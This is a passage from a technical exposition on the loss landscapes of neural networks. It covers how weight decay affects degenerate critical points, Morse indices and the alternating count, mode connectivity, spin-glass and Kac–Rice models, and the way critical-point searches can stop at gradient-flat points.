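If c₁ = 0.1 and c₂ = 0.2, e cannot equal −0.1 and −0.2 at once, so at most one neuron has nonzero weights. That leaves five critical points. The Hessian entries that link the two neurons vanish at all of them, and each neuron contributes the eigenvalues 2aᵢ² + cᵢ + e and cᵢ − e:

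| Critical points | Loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ = b₁ = ±√0.9, neuron 2 zero | 0.095 | 1.8, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 |
| a₂ = b₂ = ±√0.8, neuron 1 zero | 0.18 | 1.6, 0.4, 0.3, −0.1 | 1 |
| all weights zero | 0.5 | 1.2, 1.1, −0.8, −0.9 | 2 |

No eigenvalue is zero, so this loss is a Morse function. (Adding 1 for each point of even index and subtracting 1 for each point of odd index gives 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, the total that Morse theory requires here.)

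### Why separate coefficients work for every smooth network

The theorem of Bottman and colleagues assumes only that the activation function and the measure of error are smooth. It holds for any architecture and data set, and the regularisation coefficients can be arbitrarily small. The proof applies Lerario's result on adding c₁x₁² + … + c_dx_d² to a smooth function.

Where no coordinate is zero, the squares x₁², …, x_d² can serve as coordinates. The penalty is linear in these coordinates, and, as shown earlier, adding almost any linear function to a given function makes it Morse. Changing coordinates does not affect whether a critical point is degenerate.

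This fails where some coordinates are zero, because x² is not a valid coordinate near x = 0. Lerario therefore fixes which coordinates are zero and applies the first argument to the rest. For almost every choice of the nonzero coordinates' coefficients, the function restricted to those coordinates has only non-degenerate critical points, and therefore only countably many of them. The coefficients of the zero coordinates don't move these points but do appear in the full Hessian. The determinant of the full Hessian is a polynomial in these coefficients, and its leading term is, up to a constant, their product times the determinant of the restricted Hessian. That term is not zero, so the determinant is zero only for exceptional coefficients.

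The two-neuron network gives an example of an exceptional choice. Both coefficients of neuron 1 stay at 0.1, but a₂ and b₂ now have separate coefficients p and q. At the critical points where only neuron 1 is active, the Hessian block for neuron 2 has diagonal entries p and q and off-diagonal entries −0.1. Its determinant, pq − 0.01, is zero when p = q = 0.1 and also when p = 0.05 and q = 0.2. With the second pair, the minima form the ellipse a₁ = b₁, a₂ = 2b₂, a₁² + 2b₂² = 0.9. Using different coefficients is therefore not always enough to isolate the critical points, although a random choice avoids all such coincidences with probability one.

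Mehta, Chen and colleagues had already proposed separate regularisation coefficients in *The loss surface of deep linear networks* (2018). They proved that, for almost every choice of these coefficients, all critical points of a regularised linear network that have no zero weights are isolated and non-degenerate. They extended the result to points with some zero weights, but checked non-degeneracy only in the directions of the nonzero weights. Lerario's determinant argument covers the other directions.

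Mehta and colleagues also computed every critical point of some small networks. They started with a system of polynomial equations that is easy to solve, then tracked its complex solutions while gradually changing the system into the gradient equations. For a network with three inputs, two hidden units and three outputs, they tried 1,000 random combinations of data and coefficients. The gradient equations are 12 cubic equations in 12 unknowns, so they can have up to 3¹² = 531,441 isolated complex solutions. They found 2,537 complex solutions, and never more than 73 real ones.

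Separate coefficients can also create spurious minima, which unregularised linear networks with squared loss do not have. In one network of this size, Mehta and colleagues found four minima with a loss of 7.137 and four more with a loss of 7.168.

### How much does isolation change in practice?

The new eigenvalues can be very small. At the minima of the two-neuron network, the eigenvalue that replaces the zero is c₂ − c₁. If the coefficients are 0.1 and 0.1001, this eigenvalue is 0.0001, and the earlier bound 2m/K guarantees isolation only within a radius of about 0.00005.

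In this case the bound is very loose. The nearest other critical point is the origin, about 1.34 away, and the saddles are about 1.90 away. Making the coefficients more similar does not bring these points closer together. To a first approximation, the new critical points lie at the minima and maxima of the penalty restricted to the old circle, and scaling the difference between the coefficients does not move them. More similar coefficients do make the loss flatter between the minima and the saddles. With coefficients 0.1 and 0.1001, the loss rises by only about 0.00009 from a minimum to a saddle along the valley where the circle was.

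Training moves through this valley very slowly. Under gradient flow, the sum uᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ changes at the rate −(e + cᵢ)uᵢ. Both neurons share the same error, so

u₂/u₁ shrinks exactly in proportion to e^(−(c₂ − c₁)t),

where the e on the right is the usual base of the exponential. Reducing this ratio by a factor of 100 takes 46 units of time if the coefficients are 0.1 and 0.2, but about 46,000 if they are 0.1 and 0.1001. A training run of ordinary length would stop somewhere on the old circle in the second case, as if the minima were still continuous.

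Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, found the same problem in larger networks. A linear autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow hidden layer. If each hidden unit has a different regularisation coefficient, and none is too large, every local minimum is global and the minima differ only in the signs of the hidden units. Each unit then represents one principal component, a direction in which the data vary most. Training quickly finds the space that these directions span, but takes much longer to rotate the hidden units into line with them, and the training loss hardly changes during this second stage.

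Bao and colleagues derived a lower bound on the ratio of the largest to the smallest Hessian eigenvalue at the minima. This ratio governs how fast gradient descent converges near them. If k hidden units learn components with variances k, k − 1, …, 1, the bound is about 583 for k = 10 and 6,173 for k = 20, even with the best regularisation coefficients. They made convergence much faster by adding a term to the update that rotates the hidden units directly.

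Very small regularisation coefficients cause a similar problem. Mehta and colleagues observed that the Hessians at the isolated critical points become more ill-conditioned as all the coefficients approach zero.

### Why a single coefficient leaves continuous minima in linear networks

Under ordinary weight decay, a linear network BAx keeps some of the continuous symmetries described earlier. Rotating the hidden layer replaces A with QA and B with BQᵀ, where Q is a rotation matrix. This preserves the network's output and the sums of squares of the entries of A and B, so neither the loss nor the penalty changes. Any minimum where A and B are not both zero therefore lies in a continuous set of minima.

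Bottman and colleagues prove this for linear networks of any depth with squared loss. They assume that every hidden layer has at least two units and is at least as wide as the input and output layers, and that the best linear fit to the data is not constant. The regularised loss then has a continuous set of global minima for every small enough coefficient. The coefficient must be small because strong weight decay can make zero weights optimal, as happens in the two-neuron network when the common coefficient reaches 1.

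A hidden layer with one unit has no rotational symmetry, only a sign symmetry. Mehta and colleagues give an example with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs. Without a penalty, its critical points include a curve of saddles and a curve of minima. Penalising all weights with the same coefficient, 0.01, leaves five critical points, two of them global minima and three of them saddles. With two hidden units, however, they found a continuous family of critical points that remains under ordinary weight decay.

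How much degeneracy remains depends on the rank r of the learned map. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, calculated the full Hessian spectrum for one hidden layer of h units, assuming that the correlations in the data share the same principal directions. At the minima, the number of zero eigenvalues is

r(h − r) + r(r − 1)/2.

For 10 inputs, 10 outputs, 100 hidden units and r = 10, 945 of the 2,000 directions are flat. Without weight decay 1,900 are flat, so the penalty removes about half of them. The rest all come from rotations, so the minima satisfy the Morse–Bott condition even though they are not isolated. As weight decay gets stronger, the rank drops by one each time the coefficient passes the strength of one of the input-output correlations.

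Deeper linear networks also keep continuous sets of critical points when regularised. *Error Bound Analysis for the Regularized Loss of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) describes the critical points of regularised networks whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers, and finds that these points generally form a union of connected sets. *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) examines when every critical point is either a local minimum or a strict saddle, which would rule out the non-strict saddles of unregularised networks.

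Regularisation can make the landscape worse by turning a non-strict saddle into a spurious minimum. Adding ½c(a² + b² + w²) to the three-weight loss (abw − 1)²/2 changes all three Hessian eigenvalues at the origin from 0 to c, so the origin becomes a non-degenerate local minimum with loss ½. For c = 0.1, gradient flow from three equal positive weights ends there if the weights start below about 0.1. If they start higher, they converge to about 0.96, where the loss is about 0.145. Formulas in Ladewig and colleagues imply that the nonzero minimum stops being global when c exceeds about 0.40 and disappears at about 0.47.

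### A penalty on the product of the layer norms

Xu, Rangamani and colleagues proposed a different penalty, a coefficient c times the product of the squared norms of all the weight matrices. In the two-weight network this is ca²b², so the regularised loss still depends on the weights only through ab. The penalty moves the minima to the hyperbola ab = 1/(1 + 2c), but they are still not isolated.

For networks with at least two hidden layers, Bottman and colleagues prove that the regularised loss is neither Morse nor Morse–Bott, whether the activation function is linear or not. Their proof uses Cooper's core locus, the set where at least three weight matrices are zero. Each zero matrix contributes a squared factor to the penalty, so near these points the penalty is bounded by a constant times the sixth power of the displacement. It therefore changes neither the gradient nor the Hessian there,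 and the whole set of degenerate critical points remains.

### Is weight decay enough for smooth nonlinear networks?

A nonlinear activation function usually breaks the hidden layer's rotational symmetry. Bottman and colleagues therefore expect ordinary weight decay to make the loss Morse for nonlinear networks with enough data. As a first step, they conjecture that with a smooth nonlinear activation and at least two examples, the unregularised loss has no rotational symmetry that moves a critical point.

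As worded, this conjecture is too broad. In a tanh network with four inputs and two examples, the part of a neuron's incoming weights that is perpendicular to both examples doesn't affect the loss, so one can rotate it freely in a plane, and this moves critical points. Under weight decay, the rotation doesn't move critical points, because the penalty forces that part of the weights to be zero at every one of them. A useful version of the conjecture would therefore have to be about critical points of the regularised loss.

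Networks with some smooth nonlinear activations still have continuous sets of minima under weight decay. Suppose the activation is exactly σ(u) = u for u between −1 and 1 and bends smoothly outside that interval. Two such neurons, without biases, are trained to map 1 to ½ and −1 to −½, using half the average squared error and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1. The points with aᵢ = bᵢ and a₁² + a₂² = 0.4 form a circle of local minima. On this circle, the inputs to the activation never exceed 0.64 in size, so the network behaves exactly like a linear one.

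No proof or counterexample seems to have appeared by December 2026 for the remaining activations, such as tanh, the sigmoid and softplus, which are not linear on any interval. Mehta and colleagues cite experiments on tanh networks with one hidden layer, in which the persistent zero eigenvalues disappeared once weight decay applied to all weights and biases. This supports the expectation, but only at the points the experiments reached.

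Ruling out rotations would not be a complete proof either, since a critical point can be degenerate for other reasons. Bottman and colleagues prove that weight decay is enough for functions that meet a condition on their second derivatives. But the condition allows at most one zero Hessian eigenvalue at each critical point of the unregularised function, and typical networks have many more.

### ReLU networks keep their split neurons

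The theorem on separate coefficients does not cover ReLU networks, whose loss is not smooth, but ordinary weight decay removes their rescaling symmetry. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights w by s and dividing its outgoing weight a by s makes its penalty proportional to s²|w|² + a²/s², which has a single minimum over positive s. At a minimum with nonzero weights, |w| therefore equals |a|.

Weight decay does not prevent a neuron from being split, however. Suppose the layer also contains a spare neuron whose weights are all zero. For any t between 0 and 1, replace the pair with

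(√t w, √t a) and (√(1−t) w, √(1−t) a).

The two neurons contribute ta max(0, w·x) + (1 − t)a max(0, w·x), which equals the original a max(0, w·x). Their squared weights also add to the original |w|² + a². The function and the penalty are therefore the same for every t, so a global minimum with a spare neuron belongs to a continuous family of global minima. The argument works in any hidden layer, and with biases if one treats them as incoming weights.

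Replacing the linear neurons in the two-neuron example with ReLU neurons leaves only the quarter of the circle where both weights are non-negative. Each point on this arc splits one neuron in a different proportion. If the penalty coefficients are unequal, the penalty changes steadily with t, so the arc no longer consists of critical points.

Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, exactly characterised all the global minima of such networks with one hidden layer and one input variable. Suppose the data include positive and negative inputs, and the penalty is weak enough for the network to use both. Neurons with positive incoming weights respond only to positive inputs, and at a global minimum the squares of those weights must add up to a fixed total. The squares of the negative incoming weights must add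 up to their own fixed total. With m neurons, these two constraints leave a set of global minima of dimension m − 2, compared with 2m − 2 without weight decay.

With two neurons, one for each sign, the regularised minima are isolated, but adding a third neuron joins them into one connected set. For inputs with several components, *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* (2024) shows that connectivity can change with width in more complicated ways.

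*Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (Mishkin and Pilanci, 2023) describes the minima for any number of inputs by rewriting the training of a network with one hidden layer as a convex problem. It gives conditions under which the solution is unique up to permuting and splitting neurons. *Benignity of loss landscape with weight decay* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) shows that spurious minima disappear once the width is at least of order min(nᵈ, 2ⁿ), for n examples with d inputs. This width is enormous for most data sets. For example, it is of order 10³⁰ for 1,000 examples with 10 inputs.

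Milne (2019), in *Piecewise Strong Convexity of Neural Networks*, proves that for a ReLU network with weight decay, every local minimum is isolated within a region of parameter space where the error is small compared with the weight decay coefficient. This does not contradict the splitting argument, because the only local minimum in that region is the point where all weights are zero. At any other minimum, the errors must be large enough to balance the penalty's gradient on each layer, and Milne's condition excludes errors of that size. In the two-neuron example with coefficient 0.1, the nonzero minima have an error of exactly −0.1, so they lie outside the region.

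These results concern critical points of the regularised loss, but AdamW, a common optimiser, does not follow the gradient of that loss. It shrinks the weights in a separate step, without the adaptive scaling it applies to the gradient. Eshima and Yamada trained ReLU networks with weight decay so strong that zero weights were the only global minimum. The weights collapsed to zero under stochastic gradient descent but not under AdamW.

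## What do Morse indices reveal about the landscape as a whole?

Morse indices restrict how the minima and saddles of a loss can be arranged. If every critical point is non-degenerate and the loss grows to infinity in every direction, the indices obey a fixed arithmetic rule, and separate low-loss regions can merge only at saddles of index 1. There is much weaker support for the better-known claim that critical points with a higher loss have a higher index. The evidence for it comes from models of random functions and from numerical searches that often stopped at points that were not critical.

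### How the low-loss region grows

Let M_c be the set of parameter settings with a loss of at most c. If the loss grows to infinity in every direction, each M_c is bounded, and its topology changes only when c passes a critical value. If there are no critical values between two levels, following the gradient downhill shrinks the larger M_c onto the smaller one, since the gradient is never zero on the way.

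Suppose c rises past the loss of a non-degenerate critical point p of index k. In the coordinates of the Morse lemma, the loss near p is L(p) − |u|² + |v|², where u contains the k downhill coordinates and v the others. When c is just below L(p), M_c contains points on every side of p in the u directions, but not p itself. When c reaches L(p), this gap closes. Up to continuous deformation, M_c gains a cell, which is a k-dimensional ball attached along its boundary sphere.

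A minimum has index 0, and its cell is a single point with no boundary, so M_c gains a new component. The cell of an index-1 saddle is a line segment. If its two ends lie in different components, the segment joins them; otherwise it creates a loop. When the index k is 2 or more, the cell's boundary sphere is connected, so it lies in a single component and the number of components stays the same. A disc (k = 2) can fill in a loop.

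The three-weight network with weight decay shows components appearing and merging. Its loss is (abw − 1)²/2 + 0.05(a² + b² + w²). At every critical point except the origin, the three weights have the same size t and a positive product, and t(1 − t³) = 0.1. This equation has two positive solutions, each with four possible patterns of signs:

| Critical points | Number | Loss | Index | Components of M_c afterwards |
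|---|---|---|---|---|
| weights of size 0.96 | 4 | 0.145 | 0 | 4 |
| origin | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| weights of size 0.10 | 4 | 0.5005 | 1 | 1 |

The four saddles connect the component around the origin to each of the other four components. Every path from one global minimum to another must therefore reach a loss of about 0.5005.

### The alternating count

The Euler characteristic of a shape made of cells is the number of cells of even dimension minus the number of cells of odd dimension. Each critical point of index k thus changes the Euler characteristic of M_c by (−1)ᵏ. Once c exceeds every critical value, M_c has the same topology as the whole parameter space. That space contracts to a point, so its Euler characteristic is 1. If n_k is the number of critical points of index k, and the total number is finite, then

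n₀ − n₁ + n₂ − n₃ + … = 1.

In the three-weight example, the sum is 5 − 4 = 1. The regularised two-neuron network has two minima, two index-1 saddles and one index-2 saddle, which give 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. As the loss threshold rises, this network's low-loss region starts as two separate pieces, the two index-1 saddles connect them into a ring, and the index-2 saddle fills in the ring.

The rule implies that the number of critical points is always odd, which is useful for checking computed lists. Mehta, Chen and colleagues found at most 73 real critical points for their small linear networks, which is consistent with the rule. Their count of 2,537 complex solutions is also consistent, because non-real solutions come in pairs and don't change whether the total is odd.

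Morse theory also gives a lower bound on the number of index-1 saddles. M_c is connected once c is large enough, and only index-1 saddles join components, so there must be at least n₀ − 1 of them. If a loss satisfies the assumptions and has a minimum with ten different neurons in one layer, permuting those neurons gives 10! = 3,628,800 copies of the minimum, so the loss has at least 3,628,799 index-1 saddles.

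The count can fail if the loss does not grow in every direction. The cross-entropy loss log(1 + e^(−θ)) has no critical points, so its sum is 0. The region where the loss is at most c is empty for c = 0 but non-empty for every positive c, even though the loss has no minimum.

For Morse–Bott functions, a bounded critical manifold of index k contributes (−1)ᵏ times its Euler characteristic to the sum. In the two-neuron network with equal penalties, the minima form a circle, whose Euler characteristic is 0, and the only other critical point is the origin, with index 2. The sum is again 0 + 1 = 1. Unequal penalties replace the circle with two minima and two saddles, which also contribute 2 − 2 = 0.

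### Why do trained networks seem to be connected?

Researchers can usually connect two trained networks by a path of networks that all have low loss, a property called mode connectivity. The path generally has to curve, because accuracy can fall to 20–30% on the straight line between two networks with over 90% accuracy. One way to find a better path is to train the control point of a curve to minimise the average loss along it.

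Akhtiamov and Thomson (2022), in *Connectedness of loss landscapes via the lens of Morse theory*, point out an apparent conflict between Morse theory and the connectedness of the low-loss region. Each local minimum above the global one adds a component to this region, so the region cannot be connected just above that minimum's loss. They consider two explanations. The trained networks could be at minima, with index-1 saddles only slightly higher, or training could have stopped at saddles.

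To decide between these, they trained three small networks on the image sets MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing) and counted the negative Hessian eigenvalues:

| Network | Parameters | Data | Average index before training | Average index after training | Share of eigenvalues after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 552 | MNIST | 183 | 233 | 42% |
| Convolutional | 552 | FashionMNIST | 189 | 239 | 43% |
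| One hidden layer | 7,960 | MNIST | 1,186 | 1,980 | 25% |
| One hidden layer | 7,960 | FashionMNIST | 2,841 | 3,638 | 46% |
| Two hidden layers | 8,070 | MNIST | 1,410 | 2,034 | 25% |
| Two hidden layers | 8,070 | FashionMNIST | 2,722 | 3,593 | 45% |

They conclude that training ended at saddles of high index, and that lower minima and index-1 saddles must exist below them.

The numbers do not establish this. Akhtiamov and Thomson report no gradient norms, so the final points may not be close to any critical point. Most of the eigenvalues are also near zero, where rounding errors can determine their sign. For example, some border pixels in MNIST are black in every image. The first-layer weights on these pixels have no effect on the loss, so the corresponding eigenvalues are exactly zero, but a computer may return tiny negative numbers.

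In the theoretical part, Akhtiamov and Thomson assume a Morse function on a large closed ball. To obtain one, they add a very small weight decay term, which shifts all the Hessian eigenvalues upwards, and choose its coefficient so that none of them is zero. They acknowledge that this argument is loose. Changing the coefficient also moves the critical points, and ordinary weight decay leaves continuous sets of minima in wide linear networks and in ReLU networks with spare neurons.

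Those continuous sets suggest a third explanation for mode connectivity. If the global minima form one connected set, no index-1 saddle is needed to connect them. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues proved that one extra neuron per layer is enough to make the global minima connected in the networks they studied.

### Counting degenerate and symmetric critical points

The alternating count extends to degenerate critical points through the degree of the gradient. To find the degree of an isolated critical point, one tilts the loss slightly so that only non-degenerate critical points remain nearby, then adds up their values of (−1)^index. Tilting x³ leaves either no critical point or a maximum and a minimum, so the degree is 0. The monkey saddle splits into two ordinary saddles, so its degree is −2. The degree of a bounded region is the same signed sum over all the critical points inside it. It stays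 constant while the loss changes continuously, provided no critical point ever lies on the region's boundary.

A region with nonzero degree must contain a critical point, but a region with degree zero may or may not contain one. Liu gets more information by using the symmetries of the loss, which give a list of integers, one for each type of symmetry. If the integer for some type is nonzero, the region contains a critical point with at least that much symmetry.

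The four-neuron softplus network shows why this helps. All its critical points lie within a distance of 10 from the origin, and the degree of the gradient on this ball is 1. The saddle at which all sixteen weights are equal has index 12, so it contributes +1. The contributions of the other critical points add up to 0, so the ordinary degree gives no evidence that they exist.

The same count can be made using only weight matrices with one value on the diagonal and another value everywhere else. The gradient at such a matrix has the same form, because the renumberings that preserve the matrix also preserve the gradient. A critical point of the loss within this two-dimensional set is therefore a critical point of the full loss. Within the set, the known saddle has only the eigenvalues 1.1472 and −0.1128, so it has index 1 and contributes −1. The total is still 1, so there must be at least one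 other critical point in the set, and the others must together contribute 2. Liu's method combines such counts for all types of symmetry and detects six patterns of weights in this network.

Symmetry also matters for continuous families of critical points. Another of Liu's examples is a network with 24 parameters whose symmetries include all three-dimensional rotations and reflections. One of its critical points belongs to a three-dimensional family and has a Hessian with 12 negative, 3 zero and 9 positive eigenvalues. The family's Euler characteristic is 0, so the family contributes nothing to the ordinary degree, whatever its index. Liu instead counts only in the 21 directions across the family. A specially designed regulariser lowers the index from 12 to 7 without changing the loss further out, and the symmetry index shows that other critical points must then exist in the surrounding region.

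The third example is a small transformer with one attention head and 45 parameters, which learns to return its input unchanged. Its zero-loss minima include an 18-dimensional flat set. Liu adds a regulariser that leaves six flat discs of critical points at distances between ½ and 5/4 from the origin. The discs are two-dimensional, but the Hessian has four zero eigenvalues at each of these points, so even the Morse–Bott condition fails. Each disc acts like a minimum within its plane and has degree 1. In the other two flat directions, the loss has a monkey saddle, with degree −2. Each disc therefore contributes 1 × (−2) = −2, and the six discs contribute −12 in total.

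The more detailed symmetry index guarantees critical points at which all three units in one half of the attention head are identical, and so are two of the three in the other half. But Liu chose the regulariser so that the critical points would be known in advance. The example shows that the calculation works with highly degenerate points, but gives no new information about transformers trained in practice.

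The method requires a twice continuously differentiable loss, a bounded region with no critical points on its boundary, and a compact symmetry group, such as permutations or rotations. Rescaling a ReLU neuron gives a non-compact group, as does multiplying an attention head's query matrix by an invertible matrix and compensating in the key matrix. These symmetries can move a critical point arbitrarily far away, so the resulting family of critical points crosses the boundary of any bounded region around the original point. Liu leaves open whether normalising the weights could solve this problem.

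### Does the index rise with the loss?

Topology constrains the numbers of minima and saddles but not their losses. The idea that critical points with high loss are nearly always saddles came from physics. In 2007, Alan Bray and David Dean studied random Gaussian functions of N variables. They found that if you plot each critical point's index, as a fraction of N, against the function's value there, almost all the points lie close to a rising curve. Points far from the curve become exponentially rare as N grows.

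The explanation comes from random matrix theory. The eigenvalues of a large random symmetric matrix follow a semicircular distribution centred on zero, so half of them are negative. At a critical point of a random Gaussian function, the Hessian's eigenvalues follow the same distribution, shifted by an amount that depends on the function's value. Lower values shift it to the right. A shift of half the semicircle's radius leaves about 20% of the eigenvalues negative, and a shift of the full radius leaves almost none. Minima should therefore occur only near the bottom of the function's range.

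Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, tested this prediction on small networks trained on reduced images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. They used Newton's method to search for critical points near points along the training paths and, for MNIST, also near random weights. At the critical points they found, the loss rose with the fraction of negative Hessian eigenvalues, and the distribution of eigenvalues shifted to the left as the loss increased. The distribution was not a semicircle, however, and many eigenvalues were close to zero.

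They also proposed an optimiser, saddle-free Newton, that divides the gradient along each Hessian eigenvector by the absolute value of the eigenvalue. Ordinary Newton steps divide by the eigenvalue itself, which reverses the step along directions of negative curvature and makes saddles attractive. When ordinary training of a deep autoencoder stalled at an error of 1.0, switching to saddle-free Newton lowered the error to 0.57, below the previous record of 0.69. This is consistent with saddles slowing training, but a method that takes longer steps in flat directions would also speed up progress along a gently sloping valley.

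### The spin-glass model

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to derive the pattern from the structure of a network. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each active path contributes its input times the product of the weights along it. For a network with H layers of weights, Choromanska and colleagues simplify this sum until the loss becomes, up to constants,

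Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X_{i₁…i_H} w_{i₁}⋯w_{i_H},

where the X are independent Gaussian numbers and the squares of the Λ weights add up to Λ. This is a spherical spin glass, a physical model of a disordered magnet, whose critical points mathematicians had already analysed.

In the limit of large Λ, all critical points whose index stays bounded lie in a narrow band of losses. The lowest layer of this band has only minima, the next has minima and index-1 saddles, and so on. For H = 3, the formulas put the band between about −1.657Λ and −1.633Λ. At Λ = 1,000, they give an average of roughly 10¹⁵⁰ critical points, of which fewer than a million are minima.

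Real networks violate the assumptions behind this model:

- Each path has its own independent input. A network with 100 inputs and 25 hidden units has 2,500 paths, so the model replaces 100 numbers with 2,500.
- Whether a path is active does not depend on the inputs. In a ReLU network, the inputs and the weights determine it.
- A few distinct weights repeat evenly throughout the network, and their total size is fixed.

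Choromanska and colleagues say that some of their assumptions may be unrealistic. Their simplification also removes the continuous symmetries that make the critical points of real networks degenerate.

Their experiments nevertheless agreed with the model in some respects. They trained 1,000 networks at each of several sizes from 25 to 500 hidden units, and the final test losses, after rescaling, varied less in larger networks. In networks with 10 to 100 hidden units, on the order of 1% of the eigenvalues at the final points were negative. They treated every eigenvalue smaller than 0.001 in absolute value as zero. Akhtiamov and Thomson describe no such cutoff and found fractions of 25–46%. The networks also differ, but the contrast suggests that a measured index can depend strongly on how tiny eigenvalues are treated.

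Another argument relies less on spin glasses. For squared loss, the Hessian is the sum of a part with no negative eigenvalues and a part that is proportional to the errors and can have eigenvalues of both signs. We would therefore expect more negative eigenvalues at a higher loss. Petersen and Zech present a version of this argument and note that the result it comes from needs "quite strong assumptions".

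None of these arguments rules out bad minima in a particular network. Arjevani and Field's type A minima stay bad however large the network and its teacher become, and the origin is also a bad minimum in the regularised three-weight network.

### Average counts for simple learning models

More recent work counts critical points for actual training losses, using a formula that Mark Kac and Stephen Rice developed in the 1940s. For a random loss L, the average number of critical points in a region is

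∫ p_θ(0) · E[ |det H(θ)| given that ∇L(θ) = 0 ] dθ,

where p_θ(0) is the probability density of the gradient at the value zero. The determinant corrects for how quickly the gradient passes through zero. Where it changes quickly, it spends little time near zero, so the density alone would count that critical point too little.

The function f(x) = A cos x + B sin x, with independent standard Gaussian A and B, provides a check. It has exactly two critical points on the circle from 0 to 2π. At every x, the first and second derivatives are independent standard Gaussian variables. The first derivative has density 1/√(2π) at zero, and the second derivative has average absolute value √(2/π). Their product is 1/π, and integrating it over a length of 2π gives 2.

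The formula requires that degenerate critical points occur with probability zero, a condition that *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) states explicitly. It therefore does not apply directly to a network whose critical points form continuous sets. *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension* (2025) uses this approach to give general theorems about the local minima of training losses.

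Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, apply it to phase retrieval, the task of recovering a unit vector θ* from the absolute values of its inner products with n random Gaussian vectors. This amounts to training a single neuron with a squared output. The number of critical points grows or shrinks exponentially with the dimension d, at a rate that depends on the ratio n/d.

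At points perpendicular to θ*, which resemble random starts, the predicted minima lie in a band of losses above the global minimum of zero. The band narrows with more data and disappears when n/d reaches about 7.49. When data are scarce, the average number of bad minima can therefore be exponentially large, which contradicts the simple picture that all minima are nearly as good as the global one.

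The calculation cannot distinguish a minimum from a saddle with a few negative eigenvalues, because it uses the overall distribution of eigenvalues, which a few of them do not affect. Maillard and colleagues therefore check separately for a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector points partly towards θ*. As n/d increases, such an eigenvalue appears at about 2.76 for the highest-loss "minima" and at about 4.39 for the lowest-loss ones. For n/d between 4.39 and 7.49, the points in the band are therefore saddles with an escape direction towards the solution.

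In simulations with 512 dimensions, gradient descent began to succeed from random starting points at about the predicted ratio. Where it got stuck, the losses and Hessian spectra closely matched the predictions. This is stronger evidence than the spin-glass comparison, because the theory uses the same loss as the experiment.

The results are still average counts to leading exponential order, and part of the derivation is not rigorous. If the predicted average shrinks to zero, such critical points almost never exist, but a typical data set may have none even if the average grows, because a few unusual data sets could account for most of it. Maillard and colleagues also study a single neuron with its weights on a sphere, which avoids the neuron splitting and weight rescaling that make critical points degenerate in larger networks.

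### Searches that stop at the wrong points

The measurements that seemed to confirm the loss–index curve in neural networks relied on methods that can fail when the Hessian is singular. Newton's method approximates the gradient after a step p by ∇L + Hp and chooses p to make this zero. If H is singular, there may be no such p, so practical versions use the shortest p that minimizes ‖∇L + Hp‖.

This search stops at a gradient-flat point, where H∇L = 0 but the gradient ∇L is not zero. Because H is symmetric, Hp is perpendicular to every vector that H sends to zero, including the gradient. No step p can then cancel any part of the gradient, so the shortest of the best steps is p = 0. Another common method minimises half the squared length of the gradient. The gradient of that quantity is H∇L, so this method stops at the same points.

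Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, illustrate this with the function

f(x, y) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40.

Its only critical point is the minimum at (−3, 0). Along the x-axis, the slope is x³ − 6x + 9 and the second derivative is 3x² − 6, which is zero at x = √2. The slope there is about 3.34, so the point is not critical. But the slope is larger just to either side, so a method that works by reducing the slope can get stuck there.

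A full Newton step from x = 2 leads to about 1.17, where the second derivative is negative, and the next step leads back up to about 3.04. Practical methods shorten each step until it reduces the gradient. From many starting points they settle at √2, although an occasional long step takes them to the true minimum. The gradient at √2 can look like zero on a plot scaled to include the much larger initial gradient.

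A gradient-flat point does not always trap a search. In the two-weight network, the point on the line a = b with ab = 1/3 is gradient-flat, but the gradient norm is larger there than at neighbouring points on the line. A search that reduces the gradient norm therefore moves away from that point.

### How often does this happen in networks?

Frye and colleagues first tested a Newton-type method on a linear autoencoder, whose critical points are known exactly. Most successful runs reached a squared gradient norm below 10⁻³⁰. Points with a squared norm below 10⁻¹⁰ had the correct relation between loss and index. When they stopped the runs as soon as the squared norm fell below 0.01, the relation was far from correct.

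With a nonlinear activation function and the same data, no run showed the rapid final convergence typical of Newton's method. They then made 100 runs on a small nonlinear autoencoder with two hidden layers, which they trained on 10,000 MNIST images reduced to 4 × 4 pixels:

| Where the run ended after 500 steps | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Likely critical point (squared gradient norm below 10⁻¹⁰) | 14% |
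| Gradient-flat region, but not a critical point | 28% |
| Neither | 58% |

In a gradient-flat region, the gradient lies almost entirely in nearly flat directions, which the Hessian maps approximately to zero. Even the runs that ended elsewhere often passed through such regions. In 99 of the 100 runs, at least half of the gradient lay in nearly flat directions at some step.

A small gradient was not enough to identify a critical point. One run ended in a gradient-flat region with a squared gradient norm of 2 × 10⁻⁵, lower than any value that ordinary training reached on the same loss. This is still 200,000 times the cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰, but with a looser cutoff the run could be mistaken for one that reached a critical point.

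The false points also reproduced the familiar curve. When Frye and colleagues plotted the most gradient-flat point of each run, the index rose with the loss, and there were no minima at high loss. The likely critical points, by contrast, all had the same loss as a network with every parameter set to zero, and their index was low but not zero.

This undermines the experimental support for the loss–index claim in nonlinear networks. Dauphin and colleagues report no gradient cutoff for their critical points, so the paper doesn't show how many were genuine. Jeffrey Pennington and Yasaman Bahri, who reported a similar curve in 2017, accepted squared gradient norms up to 10⁻⁶. In Frye and colleagues' experiments, that value is in the middle of the range where most runs ended without finding a critical point.

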